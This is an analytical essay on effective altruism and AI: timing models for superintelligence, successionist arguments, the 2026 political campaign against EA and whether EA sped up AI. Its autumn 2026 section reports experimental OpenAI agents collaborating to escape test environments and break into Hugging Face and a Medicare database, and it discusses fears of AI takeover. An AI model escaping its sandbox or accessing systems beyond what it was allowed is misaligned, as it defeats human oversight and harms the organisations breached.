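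This case for haste depends heavily on a cure for ageing, a very optimistic medical forecast that many people who worry about AI would also dispute. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. If the risk started at 20% and safety work cut it by a tenth each year, someone with that lower life expectancy should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months.

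People's interests also conflict in ways the averages don't show. For any one person, the cut in risk that justifies a year's delay is roughly their chance of dying that year. For a healthy 20-year-old that is about 0.07 percentage points, so a cut of 0.1 points would be worth a year's wait. Someone so ill that they have a 10% chance of dying that year would need a cut of about 10 points. Bostrom discusses this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose.

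The surgery comparison fails because a heart patient can refuse an operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everybody. The people making that choice may also be willing to take more risk than the public is. In a 2021 EA Forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because such people could respond by gambling sooner.

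Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time it takes to build AGI from any pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and get help from it. That might mean weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to speed up the first stage and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

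This resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to race ahead and then use the lead to work on safety, and it has the same weakness. A company can speed up on its own, but to slow down it needs a lead or an agreement. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. A company that followed his first recommendation and hurried for years might therefore be unable to follow his second and slow down.

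In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treated Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading has some basis, since Bostrom favours reaching AGI sooner in many of his scenarios. But Bostrom also wrote that his analysis does not imply any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and partly because a pause could go wrong. For example, it might exempt the military or become a permanent ban.

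In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would ignore the paper's caveats and quote it to support a vague sense that acceleration is desirable. The abstract makes that easy because it states that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting" but omits the warning about policy. It does specify that only existing people count. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, shared the abstract in a February 2026 post also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*.

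The critic also objected that ordinary people want things besides long lives, such as happy children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" of different theories. He had also planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of existential risk, but he warned in his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this half "might never get done".

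### Counting people who are not yet born

Counting future people as well would lower the break-even reduction in risk. If the next 100 billion people count as much as those now alive, extinction would mean the loss of 108 billion lives, while a year's delay would still mean the loss of 62 million. A cut in risk of about 0.06 percentage points would then justify the delay. Counting everyone who could live in the next billion years lowers the figure to about one in a billion, as in Bostrom's 2003 calculation.

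Barnett has two replies. The first is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over such periods. Experts cannot even agree on what a housing law will do in thirty years, and no government would accept a disastrous war now for the sake of benefits in a billion years. This is a good objection to most long-range forecasts, but the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing law, because if no people are left in 2100, there will be none in 3100.

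Barnett's other, more original reply is that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AIs that did so would presumably survive and build their own civilisation. He calls this second outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not destroy the long future that Bostrom wanted to protect. Barnett concludes that only those eight billion people should count, which restores the original break-even.

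How well this argument works depends on how good the AIs' civilisation would be. The next table is again based on 100 billion future people, and shows what happens if AIs take their place.

| Value of the AIs' future compared with a human one | Cut in risk that justifies one year's delay |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 0.06 percentage points |
| 90% as valuable | 0.34 percentage points |
| Equally valuable | 0.78 percentage points |

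Small differences matter much more when the future is longer. Barnett uses Bostrom's figure of 10²³ future lives. If the AIs' future were worse by only one part in a billion, the loss would equal 100 trillion lives, over 10,000 times the number of people now alive. So Barnett's argument requires the two futures to be equally good on average, or the difference between them to be unknowable.

Many people think a future run by AIs might be worth nothing because the AIs might not be conscious. Bostrom once described a world without conscious beings as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry is confused, since he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce experiences that matter. He adds that his opponents would have to show that delay permanently changes the far future rather than just postponing a world run by AIs. The second point is stronger, because if AIs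 will take over whatever people do, a pause does little for the far future unless people use it to influence what those AIs are like.

### From impartial concern to very happy AIs

Barnett would regard human extinction as a disaster, so he is not a successionist. But successionists can start from the same premise, that the lives of AIs might matter as much as ours. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published by AI Frontiers on 9 September 2026, Dan Hendrycks tries to show where that premise could lead at an AI company. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

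Hendrycks starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the largest sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AIs can feel, their happiness counts as much as a human's. If they can also feel much more pleasure than people from the same amount of electricity, and exist in far greater numbers, giving them the resources produces the largest sum. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that the theory would require giving it everything. Hendrycks fears that somebody may build one and think it right to give it everything.

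Hendrycks's main example from philosophy is *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. They renamed the utility monster a "super-beneficiary" and wrote that in the long run, total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by such minds than in one with "life as we know it". Hendrycks introduces them as philosophers who seem comfortable surrendering the future to AIs.

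That goes further than the sentence he quotes, which compares two worlds by one measure and recommends neither. The comparison becomes a recommendation only if the reader already thinks the total is all that matters. Hendrycks does report that the paper describes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, and he compares the human share to a terrarium. But if digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would equal everything humanity has today. Bostrom's 2026 paper also suggests that he is not eager to replace people, since it is entirely about how existing humans could live longer.

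Hendrycks has a stronger point about a distinction that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes drew. "X-risk" meant a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, including AIs, and "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans in particular. The possibility that AIs wipe out humanity and then flourish is an hx-risk but not an x-risk. A utilitarian could spend an entire career on existential risk and care only about x-risk, though most people assume "existential risk" means hx-risk.

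### Who believes this at AI companies

Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, of how many people working in AI would accept the end of humanity. Critch estimates that roughly 10% would accept it because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and roughly 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive.

Critch had given a lower and much vaguer figure in October 2024. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (Critch, 2024), he thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive. Those conversations are evidence that such people exist, but they were not a survey, and people who want to discuss the end of humanity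 with Critch may be unusual.

Critch fears that companies will gradually automate mining, manufacturing and other industries until machines can run an economy that has no use for people, and that a small but increasingly powerful minority will let it happen. He does not expect successionists to seize control of a laboratory. He put the chance of extinction through this gradual automation at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of an early AGI. Obedient AI would not prevent it, because the machines might be obeying successionists. He thought effective altruists were neglecting this danger.

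The best-known successionists appeal to intelligence or evolution rather than happiness. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore reports that Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, compared AI to a child whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. Sutton also said that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction "would be OK". At a party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Effective accelerationists make similar appeals, and neither man's view has an obvious connection to EA. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thinks that few people believe AI should take over, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

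Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous because their view sounds kind and they can defend it openly. Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, lost his job after posting the other kind of successionist opinions. Hendrycks cites the Amodeis' ties to Karnofsky and Amanda Askell's former marriage to William MacAskill as evidence of the utilitarians' influence. He also says that effective altruists hold the main leadership posts in alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind.

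These ties show that EA has influence at the companies, but they are poor evidence that people there are total utilitarians, and even weaker evidence that they prefer AIs to people. Many effective altruists are not utilitarians, and sharing a house does not give people the same views on population ethics. Hendrycks's better evidence comes from writers outside the companies. Matthew Adelstein, a philosopher who has worked at the think tank Forethought, argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to get moral questions right. Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler rather than a democracy.

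Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names at AI companies would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would risk. If voters decided to keep AIs under human control for good, a utilitarian who thought this would deprive the future of enormous happiness might release an AI that could overrule the voters, and accept some chance that it would kill everyone. This is a coherent account of how a moral theory could permit someone to hasten a dangerous technology, but Hendrycks does not identify any decision to build, release or speed up an AI system that was made for this reason. Two months later, Williams called the movement too open to handing the future to AI. That is a charge about attitudes, which is easier to support than one about decisions.

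### The replies on the EA Forum

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, the EA Forum post that shared the essay, disagreed with its conclusions but said it described effective altruists more fairly than most press coverage did. The post also said effective altruists needed to have an answer ready.

One commenter answered that successionism is a bad reason to build superintelligence, even for someone who wants a universe of happy AIs. A misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals that probably wouldn't include the wellbeing of humans or AIs. Another objected that an AI with the wrong goals might still happen to maximise its own wellbeing. But a utilitarian would be unlikely to risk the whole future on that possibility when more research could improve the odds.

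The same reply weakens the link between utilitarian successionism and acceleration. Suppose an AI built today has a 10% chance of creating a vast and happy civilisation, and fifty more years of research would raise the chance to 11%. Over a future of a billion years, a fifty-year delay loses almost nothing, so the total utilitarians Hendrycks describes should accept very long delays for better odds, even if they are willing to give up humanity. A successionist who just wants the fittest intelligence to win has much less reason to wait, because any AI that defeats us has shown that it is fitter.

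A utilitarian can also want humans to stay in charge because, as another commenter pointed out, AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to build a flourishing world. The commenter added that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", which fairly describes the movement's public record. But these reasons for keeping humans in charge don't fully answer Hendrycks, since each could disappear if researchers became confident that AIs were happy.

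The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would have disliked what impartiality implied about slavery, and they were wrong. The complaint is logically sound, because a repugnant conclusion counts against a theory without refuting it. But Hendrycks also has a political argument that does not depend on impartiality being false. He thinks it would be profoundly undemocratic for a few employees to gamble with everyone's survival based on a theory most people reject, and that would be so even if the theory were true.

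His remedies are more doubtful. He suggests that the American government might block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI can do most AI research and the companies depend less on individual staff. He does not explain how officials would identify a utilitarian, or why a government that can police the philosophy of AI researchers would be safer than the researchers. He also proposes that AIs follow "eigenism", a theory that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A forum commenter replied that people may feel closer to their own sex or race, and that a table in the paper on eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

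## Autumn 2026: attacked both for slowing AI and for building it

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House memo

The political campaign against effective altruism followed a summer of accidents with AI agents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had worked together to escape their test environments and get into systems on the internet. Two days later, according to Wang, two California congressmen introduced bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited the incident in proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amended FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow AI down so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles'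 *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of development that gives large models most of their ability. In his farewell note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he warned that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends.

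Four days later Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he feared a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic much of its data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for slower development.

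Chip stocks fell, and on Monday 14 September President Trump rejected the whole idea. He told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax", according to Scribner. He also posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, a remark quoted by Futrelle (2026), in *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*

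By the next day, a Department of Defense account had linked the conspiracy to effective altruism, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". (The administration calls the department the Department of War.) Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar, included EA-linked organisations in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Mathur dates another slogan, that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", to 16 September. Mathur and Futrelle may be quoting different parts of one post, since both describe a picture of Trump with a raised fist.

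*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon already had a grievance against Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let it use Claude without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked the company's "defective altruism".

In the week of 21 September, a memo about the movement began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained it for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, attribute it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. It is therefore not a statement of government policy, though the adviser drafted it with Trump in mind.

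The author claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. A passage headed "The Anthropic knot" also discusses Amodei's sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. The author accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, abortion and veganism, but the author does not directly connect Amodei with abortion or veganism.

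Some of this is a hostile description of what effective altruists do believe. They count a child in Malawi as equal to a child in Ohio, and since a dollar buys more health in Malawi, they usually give it there. A nationalist can honestly object to that. But giving everyone equal weight is not preferring foreigners, and the lines about future people and machine minds describe views that many effective altruists reject. The memo also exaggerates Amodei's role. He signed the Giving What We Can pledge early, but Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the organisation.

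The administration was less united than its slogans suggested. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* describes a split over AI policy and officials' panic about the warnings.

### A small network without a mandate

The critics have a serious argument, though their slogans often obscure it. A few rich, unelected donors have spent a decade funding the researchers, fellowships and advocacy groups that now advise governments on AI. *Misanthropic Altruism*, an essay in the magazine *Compact*, reports that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. When an accident frightens the public, these groups already have experts for journalists to interview and proposals for Congress to consider. Officials seeking independent advice may find that most of the available specialists share the same funders. The people who would pay for a slowdown, through lost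 growth or smaller pensions, had no part in choosing the policy.

*Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026), published in the *Washington Examiner*, makes the conservative version of this criticism. It describes a charitable philosophy that grew into a wealthy global movement seeking influence over AI, and its subtitle calls the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite". The movement's membership makes the charge easier to believe. A 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 70% of effective altruists leaned left and that their average age was 32. Trump, by contrast, won a national election and opposes slowing AI down.

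The $1.25 billion overstates the movement's spending on AI, because those grantmakers also pay for work such as global health. It is still a large sum for a field in which a few dozen people can write most of the policy papers. But AI companies have far more money. Anthropic raised 65 times that amount on the stock market in November.

The network also can't make policy on its own. Its donors can pay someone to draft a bill, but they need a majority in Congress to pass it. Many Americans also share its worry about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, which makes it hard to say that effective altruists invented the worry and forced it on an unwilling country. The poll doesn't give them a mandate, though, because someone can see that risk and still oppose a law that slows AI down.

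The argument about China concerns the consequences of a slowdown, so it would matter even if every voter wanted one. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears in a year. If chip restrictions also cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, the lead lasts two years.

After Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require tests of frontier models. Amodei wanted democratic countries to agree on standards and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Olvera adds that some people in AI safety work on stopping buyers from evading export controls. The leading proposals were therefore not meant to slow only America, though they might still have that effect if China made enough of its own chips or refused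 to cooperate.

The attackers' case also depends on AI being reasonably safe, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. Trump avoids this problem by calling the danger a hoax. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control has to weigh that risk against the risk of China winning, and the slogans don't help with that comparison.

Sacks also accuses companies like Anthropic of talking about safety to get regulations that hurt their competitors, and says the final aim is a power grab by "globalist institutions". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Altman and Musk both compete with Anthropic, so their support for Amodei counts against the idea that only his company would benefit. It doesn't remove the suspicion that established companies,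 including all three of theirs, would gain if regulation kept smaller ones out.

### What the *Stanford Review* showed

Wang's investigation is the most detailed attempt to prove the attackers' case. It appeared on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. Wang claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation.

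Several of the facts are correct, and EA-linked people and money did help to organise the letter. Its organisers openly acknowledged help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has long been involved in effective altruism and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

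Other links are weaker. Wang notes that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director in 2024 and 2025, but the fund collapsed in 2022. Wang connects Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute. The institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely source of recruits for a campaign to hold technology back.

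Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee and second among contributors to Lieu's. American companies may not give directly to candidates for Congress, so such rankings add up donations from employees and political committees. The donations show that people at Anthropic wanted both men in Congress, but not that they bought the bills. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one.

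None of this shows that effective altruists planned the campaign before the incident. Wang would need evidence from before 21 July, such as a draft of the letter, a budget or messages between the organisers. A simpler explanation fits the events just as well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and people who already worried about such accidents reacted quickly, some of them because their full-time jobs allowed it. Trade associations and trade unions also prepare for moments when the public is paying attention.

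The investigation reveals little about why 1,300 employees signed. Two nonprofits can circulate a letter and collect names, but the signatories were publicly asking the government to slow down their own employers. Some were surely effective altruists. Showing that most were, or that the organisers misled the others, would require evidence about the signatories.

### A licence for wealth and for building AI

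While officials accused effective altruists of obstructing the AI industry, writers on the left accused them of giving people in the industry a moral licence. A moral licence is a good deed or intention that makes someone feel entitled to do harm. A founder may think that promising to give away his fortune excuses how he made it, or that worrying about AI makes him a suitable person to build it.

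Gyauch-Lewis made the first charge in *The New Republic* on 12 October, arguing that the Silicon Valley elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. Gyauch-Lewis also criticizes the White House, calling the administration hostile to both effectiveness and altruism. The magazine tags the article with the names of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Thiel, Musk and Bankman-Fried, and illustrates it with a photograph of Yudkowsky protesting outside OpenAI.

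These four men are very different kinds of evidence. Yudkowsky wants to shut the AI industry down, so he can hardly be justifying its work now, whatever he did for DeepMind in 2010. Thiel has compared Yudkowsky to the Antichrist. Bankman-Fried fits the charge much better, because he made a fortune to give it away and stole from his customers while doing so.

The usual evidence about Musk is his one-line recommendation of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. An earlier New Republic article, *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, treats this as the most revealing of the book's many endorsements and argues that longtermism really gets its influence from billionaires' politics. To show that Musk used the book's ideas to justify his actions, a critic would need a statement from him that a particular act, such as founding xAI, was right because it would benefit future people.

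Futrelle's article in *The Nation* attacks both sides. He ridicules the campaign against EA as a conspiracy theory that had circulated on the right for years, and quotes Trump, Hegseth, Sacks and the Breitbart columnist John Nolte at some length. Nolte had written in May that the movement's "sinister globalist goal" was itself the existential risk. Futrelle nevertheless considers the movement's excesses far worse than its pessimism about AI. The magazine illustrates those excesses with Bankman-Fried, whom its photo caption calls a "fraud-addled poster boy". His case is good evidence about donors who make money recklessly, but he never ran an AI company, so it can't show that the movement's ideas justify building one.

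The charge of "moral laundering" comes from *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026), a commentary that *Fortune* published on 5 December. Elizabeth Scharpf, a development economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, noticed that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the same day Netflix released *The Altruists*, a series about Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison.

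Half of Scharpf's complaint is about credit. Economists had measured the benefits of a dollar of aid long before effective altruists did. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee helped set up a laboratory at MIT for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes in 2003, and shared a Nobel prize with Michael Kremer in 2019. Scharpf is right that the movement didn't invent cost-effectiveness. But the economists ran the trials so that people would use the results, and a donor who buys malaria nets because of them is doing what they hoped. Scharpf makes a similar argument herself when she writes that a shortage of affordable menstrual pads costs Rwanda $215 in lost output per woman each year.

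Scharpf also names Bankman-Fried, Ellison and Anthropic's founders, and writes that promising to give away billions "doesn't excuse reckless greed today". She does not quote any of them using an EA-style argument to justify what they did. She could have quoted Bankman-Fried, who told Tyler Cowen that he would keep gambling with the Earth's existence. Ellison also testified about his contempt for rules against lying and stealing.

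Scharpf cites Anthropic's stock market filing, which has more than 90 pages on the risks of the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is alarming, but companies list such risks to satisfy securities law and protect themselves from lawsuits. The filing shows that Anthropic knows the danger, but it doesn't explain how its founders justify creating it. *Core views on AI safety* gives their justification, so it is a much better text for a critic to attack.

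Scharpf also mentions that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI rushed to sign. She calls Anthropic a paradox. The refusal is evidence that its founders believe at least some of what they say, since a company whose ethics were only for show would probably have given way to such a powerful customer. It doesn't clear them of the charge, because people can use sincere principles to excuse something worse.

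Torres makes the broadest version of the charge, calling Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. Torres predicts that Anthropic's IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars and thinks this should worry everyone. The White House memo used much the same facts about Amodei to argue that the movement is an obstacle to AI.

### The movement's answers

Effective altruists had no spokesperson to answer for them, though several people answered anyway. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considered the lack of a spokesperson a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told", according to the AFP report that eNCA republished.

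Singer replied on 20 October by citing the movement's record on global health. Donors guided by GiveWell have sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, about $4,100 per life. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he said have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also argued that effective altruists had been right about AI. A decade ago they warned that it might not follow people's wishes, and since then AI agents from OpenAI have broken into Hugging Face and the Australian government's Medicare database. He added that he was not a doomer and thought AI could go well.

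The figures refute the memo's portrayal of a movement that cares about shrimp and robots instead of people, but they are not relevant to a charge about AI. If effective altruists were pushing a bad AI policy, the nets would not make it better, and a critic like Scharpf could reply that citing past good deeds as a defence is how a moral licence works. The hacks are more relevant because they show that AI agents can escape their makers' control and cause damage, though they are far from being evidence that AI will destroy humanity.

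Singer also concedes one of the attackers' points. He writes that effective altruists "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for pacing frontier AI development. He means this as praise, but Sacks could quote it in support of his criticism. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist who spoke to AFP at the October conference, likewise said that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". That is close to what the memo's author meant by a pipeline. The two sides disagree about whether the warnings are true, and neither can settle that by tracing who paid for them.

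Singer's claim that EA has majority support is weaker. He cites *The Economist*, which put the movement on its cover as "this century's biggest idea", for the finding that most people familiar with its principles approve of them. People who choose to learn about a charitable movement probably like it more than the average voter does.

Zachary Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that its members could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity and said attendance at the conference showed the movement was recovering from the collapse of FTX. Better explanations would help with a misunderstanding about shrimp, but not with officials who understand the policy and oppose it.

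Olvera, a former diplomat, thinks people are judging the movement by its loudest minority. She lists work that rarely makes the news. Effective altruists paid for the final trial of a malaria vaccine, backed campaigns to build more housing, and helped ban the pesticides most often used in suicides. In Sri Lanka, such bans cut suicides by about 70%. She writes that most people she knows in AI safety work on specific problems such as cybersecurity and nuclear risk, and that many would rather not be called "AI safety". Only one wing puts the chance of extinction above 50%, and MacAskill found that wing's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disappointing.

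Olvera is also the most self-critical of the three. After many conversations, she suspects that some pessimists privately think disaster is less likely than they say, and express certainty to spur action. She offers this as an impression and names nobody. If she is right, Trump would still be wrong to call the danger a hoax, because a smaller risk is still real. But some people would be exaggerating it to the public, and a movement that prides itself on honest estimates has good reason to object.

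The replies mainly address the accusation of doom-mongering. None of the three defends building frontier AI in detail, perhaps because none of the respondents builds it. One reader, Vasant Dhar, raised the subject in a comment under Singer's article, complaining of effective altruists "running tech companies" who cycle through utopian promises, warnings and self-reproach. He said most people find this confusing.

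### How far both charges can be true

The two charges conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different people. Hedley helps run a nonprofit that supported a letter in favor of slowing AI, while Karnofsky works at a company that trains frontier models. Both have long histories in EA. The movement's donors have funded both kinds of work, so a critic can cite the same foundation's grants as evidence for either charge.

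Some people fit both descriptions. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, then resigned to warn people about them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes to build the best models, while asking everyone, including himself, to slow down. A joint slowdown would hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone, because its competitors would slow down too. The one step he promised to take without waiting for others was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

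The charges contradict each other on whether the people accused are sincere. Carroll describes a religion, and a believer in it would presumably want AI to slow down even if he lost money. Palihapitiya and Gyauch-Lewis, from opposite political sides, describe people who use the ideas for their own advantage. A person can believe in a danger and profit from it, but faith and greed can't each be his only reason for warning of it. Coxon's case counts against the charge of self-interest because he gave up his job, whereas Amodei kept his company.

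Sacks thinks American AI would be further ahead without the movement, while critics like Torres think the race would have been less dangerous. Both could be right about particular episodes if the movement's money helped AI companies early on and its campaigners obstructed them later, but they can't both be right about the total effect on when powerful AI arrives.

Critics on the two sides want opposite remedies. Officials who want faster AI would like EA-linked policy groups to lose their influence, but then fewer outside researchers would test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and publish what they find. Writers who object to the companies' power need people to do that work. If they also want it to be independent of the movement's donors and of the billions that Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to charity, somebody else will have to fund it.

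## Did effective altruism speed up AI? Estimates and their assumptions

EA-linked people and money helped start or build DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A few people, mostly in forum comments, have estimated how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Their figures range from a few days to three years, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they are measuring the effects of different things, from one person's research to the work of everyone at OpenAI who had EA motives.

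### What would have pushed AI forward anyway

Effective altruism contributed little or nothing to two of the largest causes of recent AI progress. One is faster and more plentiful chips. The other is the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better methods made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small experiments with and without the main innovations of those years and found that these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature explained less than another tenfold. Most of the gain came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing power used. In *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in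 AI*, they suggest that much of what looks like progress in methods may therefore be due to more computing power.

Ordinary investors also funded OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, 33 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. By October 2022 Sam Altman expected competition from smaller companies too. In an email that Willison (2026) reproduces, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was best known for generating images.) He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. If he was right, a company that rushes to release a model can slow some of its competitors, which makes its total effect on the pace of AI harder to estimate.

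But these forces varied in strength. Google invented the Transformer and then held back from building much larger language models with it. DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*. So for a few years, two of the best-equipped organisations left an opening that OpenAI took. If EA changed the date of powerful AI by more than a few weeks, it probably did so in those years.

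### The money, and an exchange about the OpenAI grant

In July 2023 a forum user asked what would have happened without Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and the early funding for Anthropic (Remmelt, 2023, *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*).

The grant's effect is the easiest of these to estimate. OpenAI spent about $32 million in 2017, so $30 million would have covered about eleven months at that rate. Without the grant, OpenAI might have been delayed by up to eleven months if nobody had replaced the money, or by about five weeks if other donors had supplied nine-tenths of it. The effect on the whole field would have been smaller, because other laboratories would have carried on. OpenAI's costs also rose quickly, so the later instalments covered less time than the first.

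FTX supplied most of what Anthropic had raised by spring 2022, so its money mattered a great deal to the company. The money can't have had much effect on the rush that followed ChatGPT's release, because Anthropic was still withholding Claude from the public. It may have mattered more from 2023, when Anthropic became a serious competitor to OpenAI and Google.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the thread that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment. Another user, NickLaing, objected that Greenblatt had left out the most important possible harm, which was that the grant had sped up the AI race. NickLaing wrote that even if the grant had contributed only 0.001% to that speedup, it could still have been strongly negative.

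Greenblatt answered with a hypothetical trade. If the grant made the race 0.001% faster but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, he thought that would be "an amazingly good trade". If powerful AI was ten years away, a 0.001% speed-up would bring it about 53 minutes closer, so the trade is hard to dispute. But he added that the real speed-up was probably far larger and that the answer was quite sensitive to the exact figures. NickLaing liked the argument but guessed that a 0.1% speed-up, which is less than four days over the same ten years, would do more harm than a 5% change of focus would do good. He was very unsure, and thought a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

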